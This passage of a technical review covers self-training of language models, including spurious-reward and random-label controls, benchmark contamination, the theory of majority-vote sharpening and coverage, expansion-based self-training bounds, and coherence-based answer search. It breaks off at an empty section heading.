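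Their comparisons therefore use the ICM scores that Wen and colleagues published, which came from prompts with the same stray trailing space as in the example about the capital of France. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random examples by more. The original zero-shot scores were probably a little too low, which would make any method look better against them, but the ICM scores may have been too low as well.

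ICM is also slow. To decide whether to keep a new label, it recomputes the probability of every label already in the set. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least n²/2 passes through the model, or more than 32,000 for 256 examples, and Wen and colleagues report that the search needs two to four attempts per example. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end Nvidia chips (H200s). Bootstrapping with prompts of up to 128 examples labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

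### Larger training sets

The bootstraps closely match golden labels only when the training set is small. With the roughly 30,000 examples mentioned earlier, training on golden labels gave a score about 10 points higher than with a small set, while the bootstraps mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

The collapse came within one or two passes through the data. The feedback loop seems to have caused it, since generating all the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented it. But even with fixed labels, a larger training set did no better than a small one, so instability is not the only problem. A self-generated label can repeat what the model already judges to be true, and a few thousand examples seem to be enough to bring that out. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.

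This makes a tie on 2,000 examples much less impressive. It shows that golden labels had not yet taught the model much, not that self-generated labels are generally as good.

### Equally accurate random errors

Wen and colleagues tested whether these benchmarks tolerate any labels of reasonable quality, as the success of random labels might suggest. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, then put each set in long prompts for the Llama models. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results.

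The two sets must therefore differ in which labels are wrong. If most examples are easy, random flips fall mostly on easy ones, so the prompt will include some obviously correct solutions labelled False. The model then has to infer a rule that fits labels it confidently disagrees with. ICM's mistakes are more likely to fall on solutions that the model misjudges, and these don't make the rule harder to infer. Wen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task.

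The two studies suggest that the gain has two parts. Examples with any labels show the model what kind of question it faces, which accounts for most of the gain on Alpaca and over half on GSM8K verification. The rest depends on labels that fit one concept the model already has. A bootstrap also produces such labels, so the control is evidence for using self-generated labels in general. Evidence for ICM's search in particular would require comparing its labels with bootstrapped labels of equal accuracy.

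### Rewarding random and wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of control in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with five different rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the gain from each reward after 300 training steps.

| Reward | A response earns the reward if | Gain (points) |
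|---|---|---|
| True answer | its answer matches the known one | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | its answer matches a common but incorrect one | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The random reward produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. It also worked when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, though at different speeds. When the chance was zero, nothing changed, as expected, because the method learns only from differences in reward between responses.

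Rewarding wrong answers can still teach a model something useful, because many wrong answers are close to the right one and follow mostly sound reasoning. The model also still has to finish with an answer that a program can read. This explanation doesn't apply to a random reward, which doesn't depend on the answer.

The results depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gained from every reward, including the one for wrong answers, except the random one. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Smaller models tended to benefit less.

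### A habit that was already there

Shao and colleagues trace much of the Qwen2.5-Math gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a program and predicts its output as text without running it. For example, when asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model writes a short Python program, gives 10.816653826391969 as its output, and correctly answers 3√13. Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of answers without code. With the random reward, the share containing code rose to 95.6%.

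Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points, since that model has no useful habit of reasoning in code. The format reward, which is given for a boxed answer, stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when Shao and colleagues withheld it from responses containing Python. The wrong-answer reward still helped under the same restriction, so code can't be the only habit involved, and they mention less repetition as another.

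It remains to explain how random rewards could favour one habit over another. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to a question and computes an advantage for each:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the response's tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. With random rewards the advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues argue that the updates do not, because GRPO clips them. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The method maximises

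min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Once ρ is above 1 + ε, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still lowers the token's probability. Once ρ is below 1 − ε, the update can only raise that probability.

With ε = 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks upward pushes on this token. If its probability drops below 0.72, clipping blocks downward pushes and only upward ones remain. A token with an old probability of 0.1 has limits of 0.12 and 0.08, and it can cross either. Clipping therefore tends to protect what the model already does most, which in Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

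When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement over 650 steps. But runs without clipping were very unstable, and some improved by chance.

### Contamination as a rival explanation

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first part of each MATH-500 problem to continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench questions released in May 2025, after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none and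 answered 2% correctly.

The results in *Spurious Rewards* on AIME, a yearly American maths contest, fit this well. On the 2024 problems, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points. Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete a fifth of those problems when given the first 60% of the text, but none of the 2025 problems. On the 2025 problems, no substitute for true answers added more than 4.5 points.

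Wu and colleagues also generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, true rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding every incorrect answer quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination explains the effect and strong maths ability does not. But their experiment doesn't rule out a role for maths ability, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and a habit that helps on one may not help on the other. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recalling a stored answer can't explain. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story, so it may have memorised a way of solving certain familiar problems.

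### The dispute in 2026

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. According to Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, Chen and colleagues found the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal, and saw gains on models other than Qwen. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong responses for them to reinforce.

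*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against contamination as a full explanation. The study used newly generated school maths problems and saved copies of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training. A copy from the end of general pretraining gained 79.5 points on average with true rewards and 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later copy, taken just after the developers switched to more selective, task-focused data, gained 26.8 points with random rewards. Four of its eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%.

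To test Chen and colleagues' account, Mao and colleagues trained both copies on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The later copy still gained more: 13.7 points versus 2.9 with one set of responses, and 4.5 versus 0.6 with the other. Both copies were trained on the same number of rewarded wrong responses, so the difference in gains must come from the models themselves.

In one of their experiments, the training questions were strings of random tokens. When an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning came before the random tokens, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, none of the 32 runs scored above 23%. There was no maths to learn from in either case, so the instruction must have brought out behaviour that the model already had.

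These gains are erratic. Across twelve copies from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average. The highest scores also come from the best of many runs, and identifying the best run requires golden labels. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

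Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping. The explanations are compatible. Contamination probably inflates the Qwen results on older benchmarks, while the OLMo experiments show that random rewards can also work without leaked answers. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues keep the clipping explanation and write that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

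Partly random rewards also do less damage than one might expect. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed. In another experiment, wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes did steadily more harm, from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were. This seems to contradict the ICM control, where mistakes of the model's own kind were less harmful. A likely reason for the difference is that a prompt leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens the mistake at every step.

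### How much may be format or task recognition

Rewarding format alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Such gains may not even require training. On a web page that accompanies the paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that the model scored 19.4 points higher with a prompt containing irrelevant text than with its default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the markup that normally surrounds a user's message, sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the level it could already reach without the template.

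Starting scores can be misleading for this reason. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6% on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiments but 4.8% in the reversed-reward experiment above. The model and benchmark are the same, so most of the difference presumably comes from the prompt and how the checker extracts the answer. A method that starts from 4.8% can gain more than 30 points without making the model any better at maths. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who re-examined several reinforcement learning papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

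Feedback in a prompt has the same weakness. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method where a model revises its answers after reading messages about how well it did. Spurious messages also improved on the plain baseline, though less than real ones did, perhaps because being told that an answer is wrong makes the model reconsider it.

On the benchmarks where researchers have run these controls, roughly half to nearly all of a reported gain may come from learning the format, recognising the task or using a familiar strategy more often. The share is probably lower on new problems and for models without a strong habit to amplify, since random signals helped much less in those cases. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious rewards as a routine control, and Gupta and Joshi recommend random and format rewards. The matching control for self-labelling is a prompt with random labels.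 On the ICM tasks, such prompts closed all but 7–47% of the gap between zero-shot and golden prompting, and better labels could explain only that remainder.

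## Theory of self-training on a single question

When a model earns a reward for agreeing with its own majority answer, a short calculation gives the effect on a single question. Reinforcement learning usually weighs reward against change by maximising

E[r(y)] − β · KL(new model ‖ current model)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, the KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. For a fixed reward, the best new distribution is

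new probability of y = (current probability of y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and this distribution. The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the divergence falls to zero when the two distributions match.

### The majority-vote update

He and colleagues apply this formula to the majority-vote reward, which is 1 for responses that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The update multiplies the probability of every response in the first group by e^(1/β) before rescaling. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then Z = p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p, and

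new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the favoured answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). If β = 1 and the model initially gives that answer 40% of the time, three rounds with full optimisation raise p from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so these numbers are the same whether the favoured answer is right or wrong.

The odds keep growing because the penalty in each round is for distance from the current model. If it were for distance from the original model, p would stop at 0.64.

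He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 under two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the same answer wins the vote in every round.
- **Effective learning:** every update raises p.

The remaining probability, 1 − p, then shrinks geometrically at a rate of e^(−1/β) per round, or about 0.37 when β = 1. The final model gives only the answer that won the first vote, and its different ways of reaching that answer keep their original proportions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar, earlier proposition.

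The stated rate holds only if each round optimises fully, whereas real training takes one step per round. The second assumption is also not enough for the proof, because p could rise every round and never pass 0.7. Each step must also cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. If that fraction is a tenth and β = 1, then 1 − p shrinks by about 6% per round near the end instead of 63%.

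To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

A separate experiment trained the model on 25 problems individually and rewarded confidence instead of votes. The model's greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even when the greedy answer was wrong.

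### When the runner-up wins

Drawing 1,024 samples per vote takes too much compute for most training runs, and smaller votes are noisy. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers, where the model's most likely answer is right only if it samples the right one more than half the time. If it does so 60% of the time, a vote of seven is right 71% of the time and a vote of 31 about 87%. If it does so 40% of the time, the figures are 29% and 13%. More samples therefore identify the model's preferred answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is correct. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes.

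An early fluke can also decide the outcome. If the runner-up wins a few votes by chance, the reward raises its probability and makes it more likely to win again. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this happens when two answers start close together. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score,

P(runner-up wins) ≈ 1 − Φ(gap / (σ√η))

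The gap is the initial difference between the two scores, η is the step size, σ reflects the noise in the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores start tied, each answer is equally likely to win. Larger steps make the answer that starts behind more likely to win. In one simulated question with ten options and eight samples per vote, the answer that started second won 30% of the runs.

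In a real network, the answers share parameters, so making an unpopular answer less likely can also change the gap between the two leading answers. Before any training, Hwang and colleagues ran simulations of 500 multiple-choice questions that included this effect. The simulations predicted the final answer to each question more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. In the runs they continued after one answer had reached 95%, no other answer overtook it.

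An upset, in which the runner-up overtakes the leading answer, can help. For one small model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. These experiments used single-letter answers and no KL penalty, so they don't test the theorem directly. But they cast doubt on majority stability when the top two answers are close and each vote uses few samples.

### One hundred questions

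Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 70 of them its favoured answer is right, and it samples that answer half the time. On the other 30 its favoured answer is wrong, and it samples the right one 30% of the time. With one sample per question, its expected accuracy is (70 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.3) / 100 = 44%. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its favoured answer, and accuracy rises to 70%. If the favoured answer were right on only 30 questions and wrong on 70, sharpening would lower accuracy from 36% to 30%.

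Sharpening can help even if the favoured answer is wrong on most questions. With these sampling rates, it raises accuracy whenever the favoured answer is right on more than 37.5% of questions. If the favoured answer is right on 45%, accuracy rises from 39% to 45%.

In the first case, a majority vote over the original model's answers to each question could already score 70%. Training makes one sample as good as that vote, but the model stops giving correct answers that were in the minority. On the 30 questions where the most common answer was wrong, ten samples from the original model would include the right answer 97% of the time, but the sharpened model never produces it. Song and colleagues observed a milder version of this trade-off. Repeated self-improvement made a handful of samples more likely to include a correct answer, but made a large number of samples less likely to include one.

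### Rewarding probability instead of votes

Huang and colleagues mainly study a different reward, the log-probability that the original model gives to a whole response. With this reward, we get the best new distribution by raising each original probability to the power α = 1 + 1/β and rescaling so that the results sum to 1. With β = 1, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. They call a model sharpened if it gives at least 1 − δ probability to the original model's most probable response, on all but a fraction ε of questions.

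Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out what this does to accuracy:

rate of change of accuracy as α increases = Cov(correctness, log-probability)

The covariance is positive when correct responses tend to have above-average log-probability. It measures confidence-correctness alignment on each question, and its sign can change during sharpening. For example, suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% probability, the right answer 35%, and five other wrong answers 5% each, and each answer can be written in only one way. At α = 2, the right answer rises to 42% because it takes probability from the five unlikely answers. This falls to 37% at α = 4 and 26% at α = 8. Accuracy on a single question can therefore rise and then fall, as it does over whole training runs. A majority-vote reward would lower the right answer's probability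 from the start.

The two rewards can also favour different answers. If eight responses with 5% probability each give the right answer, and one response with 10% probability gives a wrong one, the vote picks the right answer because its responses total 40%, while log-probability picks the wrong one. Log-probability also tends to favour short responses. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most probable of many samples could make GPT-3.5 worse at school maths, because the chosen responses left out useful reasoning.

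Tomihari and Sato tested α = 4 on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was 50.8% with ordinary sampling and 71.4% with a slow procedure that samples approximately from the sharpened distribution. They then fine-tuned the model on responses from that procedure to 500 other problems. The trained model scored 64.3% with ordinary sampling and 72.2% at a low temperature, which favours probable tokens at each step. But the untrained model reached 68.3% at the same low temperature, so most of the gain required no training. Wu and colleagues also showed that this model can complete many MATH-500 problems from memory.

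Some sharpening happens without any reward or filter. If a model trains on exact samples of its own output, the expected change is zero, because

E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) traces the sharpening seen in practice to two departures from this ideal. Common sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, and training usually passes over the same samples more than once. The repeated passes accounted for most of the sharpening. With exact sampling and a single pass per round, the model's uncertainty stayed level.

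### Coverage

A filter can only keep a response that the model produces at least once. Huang and colleagues express this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over questions of 1 / (probability of the model's most probable response)

If that probability is 1% on every question, C is 100. A set of 100 samples then includes the response 63% of the time, and a set of 300 includes it 95% of the time.

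Fine-tuning on the most probable of several samples provably produces a sharpened model using about C · log|Π| / (δε²) samples in total, ignoring smaller factors, where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose between. In the worst case, any method that draws a fixed number of samples per question and uses the samples and their probabilities provably needs about C · log|Π| / ε². Fine-tuning on the most probable sample is therefore close to the best such method. Adapting the number of samples to each question can lower the total by replacing ε² with ε in the denominator.

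Coverage in this theorem refers to the response the model rates highest, which may not be correct. The condition is also very strict for long texts. If each of 200 tokens has a 90% probability, the whole text has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Huang and colleagues therefore extend their results to responses that are nearly as probable as the top one. Majority voting largely avoids the problem because it counts all texts that end in the same answer together.

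With 50 samples per question, fine-tuning on the most probable response improved Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% on competition maths and 2% on school maths, relative to its greedy answers. These figures are probably a little high, because they come from the best checkpoint of each run.

Online exploration can relax the coverage requirement. Huang and colleagues analyse a reinforcement learning method with a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses. It works when the possible models have enough structure that one response gives information about others, for instance when the log-probabilities depend linearly on d known features, apart from rescaling. In this linear case, the number of samples needed grows polynomially with d, even where C grows exponentially. The proof also requires the most probable response to be more probable than every other by a fixed margin.

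Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that such savings have a limit. In their setting, the reward comes from outside the model, for example from a proof checker. Exploration can make the number of rewards an algorithm has to request independent of coverage, but the running time still grows with a similar coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling. This difference probably matters even more in self-training, where the reward is easy to compute and most of the computation goes into searching for good responses.

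### The generation-verification gap

A model can also judge a response by reading and scoring it. Song and colleagues show that the gain from one round of self-training is at least the generation-verification gap minus any accuracy that fine-tuning fails to preserve. They also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement from filtering by the largest improvement possible. If filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 55% on every question, the relative gap is 15/60, or 25%.

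On maths problems, the relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining if the model reasoned in writing before giving a score. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that computing power. The absolute gap showed no such trend. When one model judged another's answers, the gap widened with a stronger judge. It narrowed with a stronger answerer, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

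Results also varied by task. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing, although checking a sudoku is easy in principle. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size. Song and colleagues concluded that recognising a fact is no easier for a model than recalling it. On school maths, repeating the process brought the gap close to zero within two or three rounds at every model size.

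More recent work revises the conclusion about facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell true claims from false ones before they could supply the answers themselves. Later training on unrelated facts also damaged recall more than recognition.

The two findings are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues mostly tested the models on wrong answers that the researchers supplied. In self-training, a model has to reject its own wrong answers, which it already finds plausible. Models can also accept too many answers as correct. After training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as true.

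The scaling result needs some caution too, because larger models were not always more reliable at checking themselves in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was more reliable than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was less reliable than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This doesn't contradict the original finding, since the study covers few models and compares parameters rather than pretraining compute.

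*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) uses a similar gap to model how training progresses. The gap is between the model's uncertainty about an ordinary response and its uncertainty about the best of several. Neither quantity measures accuracy, so the theory can describe how fast a model sharpens but not whether its answers are right.

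### Can self-training add information?

The objection that self-training can't add information rests on the data-processing inequality. Let X be the truth, M the model and M′ the model after training on its own outputs. If nothing else about X enters the process, then

I(X; M′) ≤ I(X; M)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The inequality is correct, but it limits information rather than accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong ones 30% each. Complete sharpening takes its accuracy to 100%. The new model is only a calculation from the old one, so the inequality still holds.

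As Huang and colleagues argue, information that is already present can be hard to extract. For example, the product of two large primes determines both of them, but finding them may take an enormous amount of computing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops this idea into a general theory, in which computation can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power. Sharpening fits this theory because it is a search done in advance.

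The inequality does rule out gains for a model that has no information about the answers. When Tomihari and Sato applied sharpening to a network with random weights as a control, the log-probability of its responses rose, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) adds that the inequality covers only closed pipelines, where no outside signal about X enters. A program that tests the model's code provides such a signal, but random choices during training do not. By this criterion, majority voting is closed and STaR is open, because STaR filters outputs using known answers. Using golden labels to pick the best checkpoint also lets in a little information.

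### Questions outside the training set

The majority-vote update moves probability between answers to one question. It leaves p unchanged for questions outside the training set, so it can't explain why Wen and colleagues saw gains on maths solutions that the model had not trained on. The sample bounds of Huang and colleagues do cover new questions from the same source, but they rely on a general statistical argument and assume that training chooses from a limited set of models that includes a suitably sharpened one. They don't show how training on one question changes the answer to another. Explaining that requires a theory of how questions are linked, such as the one Qiu and colleagues base on the coherence of many answers at once.

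## Theory of self-training across many questions

The simplest way to link questions is to assume that similar ones have the same answer. A model may mislabel one film review but label four paraphrases of it correctly. If a learner trained on these labels must give all five reviews the same answer, it will usually give the correct one.

### Neighbours that correct one another

Suppose a model labels 100 positive reviews, made up of 20 groups of five paraphrases, and wrongly calls ten of them negative. A new classifier is trained on these labels but must give all five reviews in a group the same label. If the ten mistakes fall in ten different groups, calling one of those groups positive contradicts one label, while calling it negative contradicts four. The classifier that fits the labels best then gets all 100 reviews right. If the ten mistakes instead fill two whole groups, the best-fitting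 classifier matches every label and so gets 10% of the reviews wrong.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turn this idea into a theorem. Two examples are neighbours if small permitted changes can make them coincide. A class has the expansion property if every small set V of its examples has a much larger neighbourhood:

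P(neighbourhood of V) ≥ c · P(V)

"Small" here means no larger than the share of mislabelled examples in the worst class. (The isolated groups above don't fully meet this condition, because a whole group has no neighbours outside itself. A looser version of the theorem only needs sets of mislabelled examples to expand.) Neighbours also have to share a true label almost always, so let μ be the fraction of examples whose true class a permitted change could alter. A classifier that best combines fitting the labels with treating neighbours alike then satisfies

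new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · label error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

With c = 5, a label error of 10% and μ = 1%, the new error is at most 7.5%. At c = 3 the first term equals the original error, so the theorem requires c > 3. It also requires that fewer than a third of the labels in each class be wrong.

The neighbours don't have to be in the training set. Wei and colleagues searched the images that a generator could produce and found correctly classified neighbours for misclassified images. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. A neural network can benefit from neighbours outside its training set because what it learns from one image also changes its output on others.

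A second theorem covers a classifier that starts with no labels. It only has to give neighbouring examples the same class and use every class often enough. Under expansion, it recovers the true classes almost perfectly, but nothing determines which name belongs to which class. ICM has the same problem with its honest and reversed labels for the four statements about honesty.

### A teacher that knows two words

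*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) applies expansion to a strong student that learns from a weak teacher. The teacher is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appears more often. Otherwise it gives no label.

A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on text representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. Paraphrases have similar representations, so the student can't easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes without also getting correctly labelled reviews wrong. To measure expansion, the researchers generated paraphrases and checked how well these paraphrases connected the correctly labelled reviews to the mislabelled ones. The table covers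 reviews that the rule labels and shows the student's worst result from five runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Upper bound on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

As expected from the measurements, the student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's error was at most 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. These results come from one dataset with two classes. The search for badly connected sets was approximate, so the true expansion may be lower than measured.

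*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) extends this theory and traces expansion to overlap points, which are examples that contain both a pattern the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can use. Yarowsky's sentences that contained both "life", which already had a label, and "animal", which didn't yet, played a similar role.

The condition is harder to meet in self-training because the teacher and the student are the same model. A model that mislabels one question will often mislabel its paraphrases too, so that whole groups are wrong. This may partly explain why Shrivastava and colleagues gained so little from 30,000 self-labelled examples. More examples with the same error don't provide the correctly labelled neighbours needed to fix it.

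### Coherence

Paraphrases are only one kind of link. An answer about honesty can make an answer about unit tests more or less likely, although the two questions look nothing alike. Qiu and colleagues therefore replace the rule that neighbours must agree with a more general one, that each answer should be predictable from the others. For answers a₁, a₂ and so on, coherence is

χ = Σₙ log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

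For an ideal Bayesian reasoner, this sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, whatever their order. But order matters somewhat for a language model that reads the answers in a prompt or trains on them. Qiu and colleagues treat this as an approximation and leave the size of the error open.

Their example concerns the sauces someone uses for burgers and fries. The table gives the probability of each combination, using 0.01 for the small number they leave unspecified.

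| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fries: mayo** | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Fries: ketchup** | 0.01 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| **Fries: other** | 0.01 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

Mayo is the least likely answer to either question alone, at 32% compared with 34% for each alternative, but mayo for both is the most likely combination. Its coherence is log₂ 0.30, or about −1.74, compared with −2.60 for mustard with ketchup. A model that answered the questions separately would miss this combination.

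However, the more coherent pair, mayo on both, is less accurate by the measure that Qiu and colleagues use elsewhere, the expected share of questions answered correctly. It gets 32% of the answers right on average, while mustard with ketchup gets 34%. Mayo on both has a higher chance of getting both answers right, 30% against 16.5%. Maximizing either measure usually selects the same answers when one set of answers is far more probable than the rest, but can select different ones when the model is unsure.

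Coherence also measures how well the answers compress. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so −χ is the number of bits needed to write down the whole set of answers. If a model gives each answer 90% probability in light of the earlier ones, 100 answers take about 15 bits, compared with 100 bits if it gives each answer 50%. Searching for the most coherent answers therefore means searching for the set with the shortest description, which favours sets that follow a few general rules.

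### Resampling one answer at a time

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers using Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. It repeatedly picks a question at random and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the other questions.

Suppose the sampler starts with mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. If it picks the burger first, the burger changes to mayo with a probability of 0.01/0.34, or about 3%. If that happens and the sampler picks the fries next, they change to mayo 94% of the time. In the long run, the sampler visits each combination in proportion to its probability in the table, so it has mayo on both 30% of the time.

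Raising the probabilities to a power β before each draw favours coherent answers more strongly. With β = 4, the sampler has mayo on both the burger and the fries 73% of the time in the long run. But the chance of changing a mustard burger to mayo while the fries have ketchup falls to about 1 in 150,000, so the sampler could take a very long time to reach mayo on both. Qiu and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Their proof covers the sampler's long-run behaviour but not how quickly it gets there, and they recommend a moderate β.

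Qiu and colleagues connect this procedure to three existing methods. One is debate, in which copies of a model argue for and against a claim and keep revising their arguments. They call this an exact case of Gibbs sampling with only two questions, "Why is this correct?" and "Why is this incorrect?" That is right if the sides take turns. In the version they write out, however, both sides reply simultaneously to the other's previous argument, so neither current argument is based on the other. In the sauce example with β = 1, simultaneous updates would combine a mayo burger with ketchup on the fries about 11% of the time instead of 1%. Their version also has no judge, so it produces two arguments written to anticipate each other, but no verdict.

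Simple bootstrapping answers the questions in sequence, using all earlier answers as context for each new one, and never revises an answer. With β = 1, this gives the same distribution as Gibbs sampling. For β near 1, the difference is at most proportional to |β − 1|, under an assumption about how quickly extra context stops mattering. Shrivastava and colleagues' bootstrap always takes the most probable answer, which corresponds to a very large β, where this result gives no guarantee. In the sauce example, their method would start with mustard or "other" for the burger and never reach mayo.

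ICM optimises mutual predictability, a variant of coherence that conditions each answer on all the others and not just the earlier ones. The two scores nearly agree when there are so many answers that adding more hardly changes a prediction, but they can differ greatly on small sets. If mayo on both had a probability of only 1%, but anyone who used mayo on one always used it on the other, mutual predictability would still give the pair a perfect score of zero, since each answer is certain given the other. Coherence would give it −6.6, because the first answer is so unlikely. Mutual predictability therefore doesn't penalise a set of answers for starting from an improbable idea, as long as the answers support each other. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity in reflective equilibrium, the process of revising principles and judgements until they agree.

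### What the theorem guarantees

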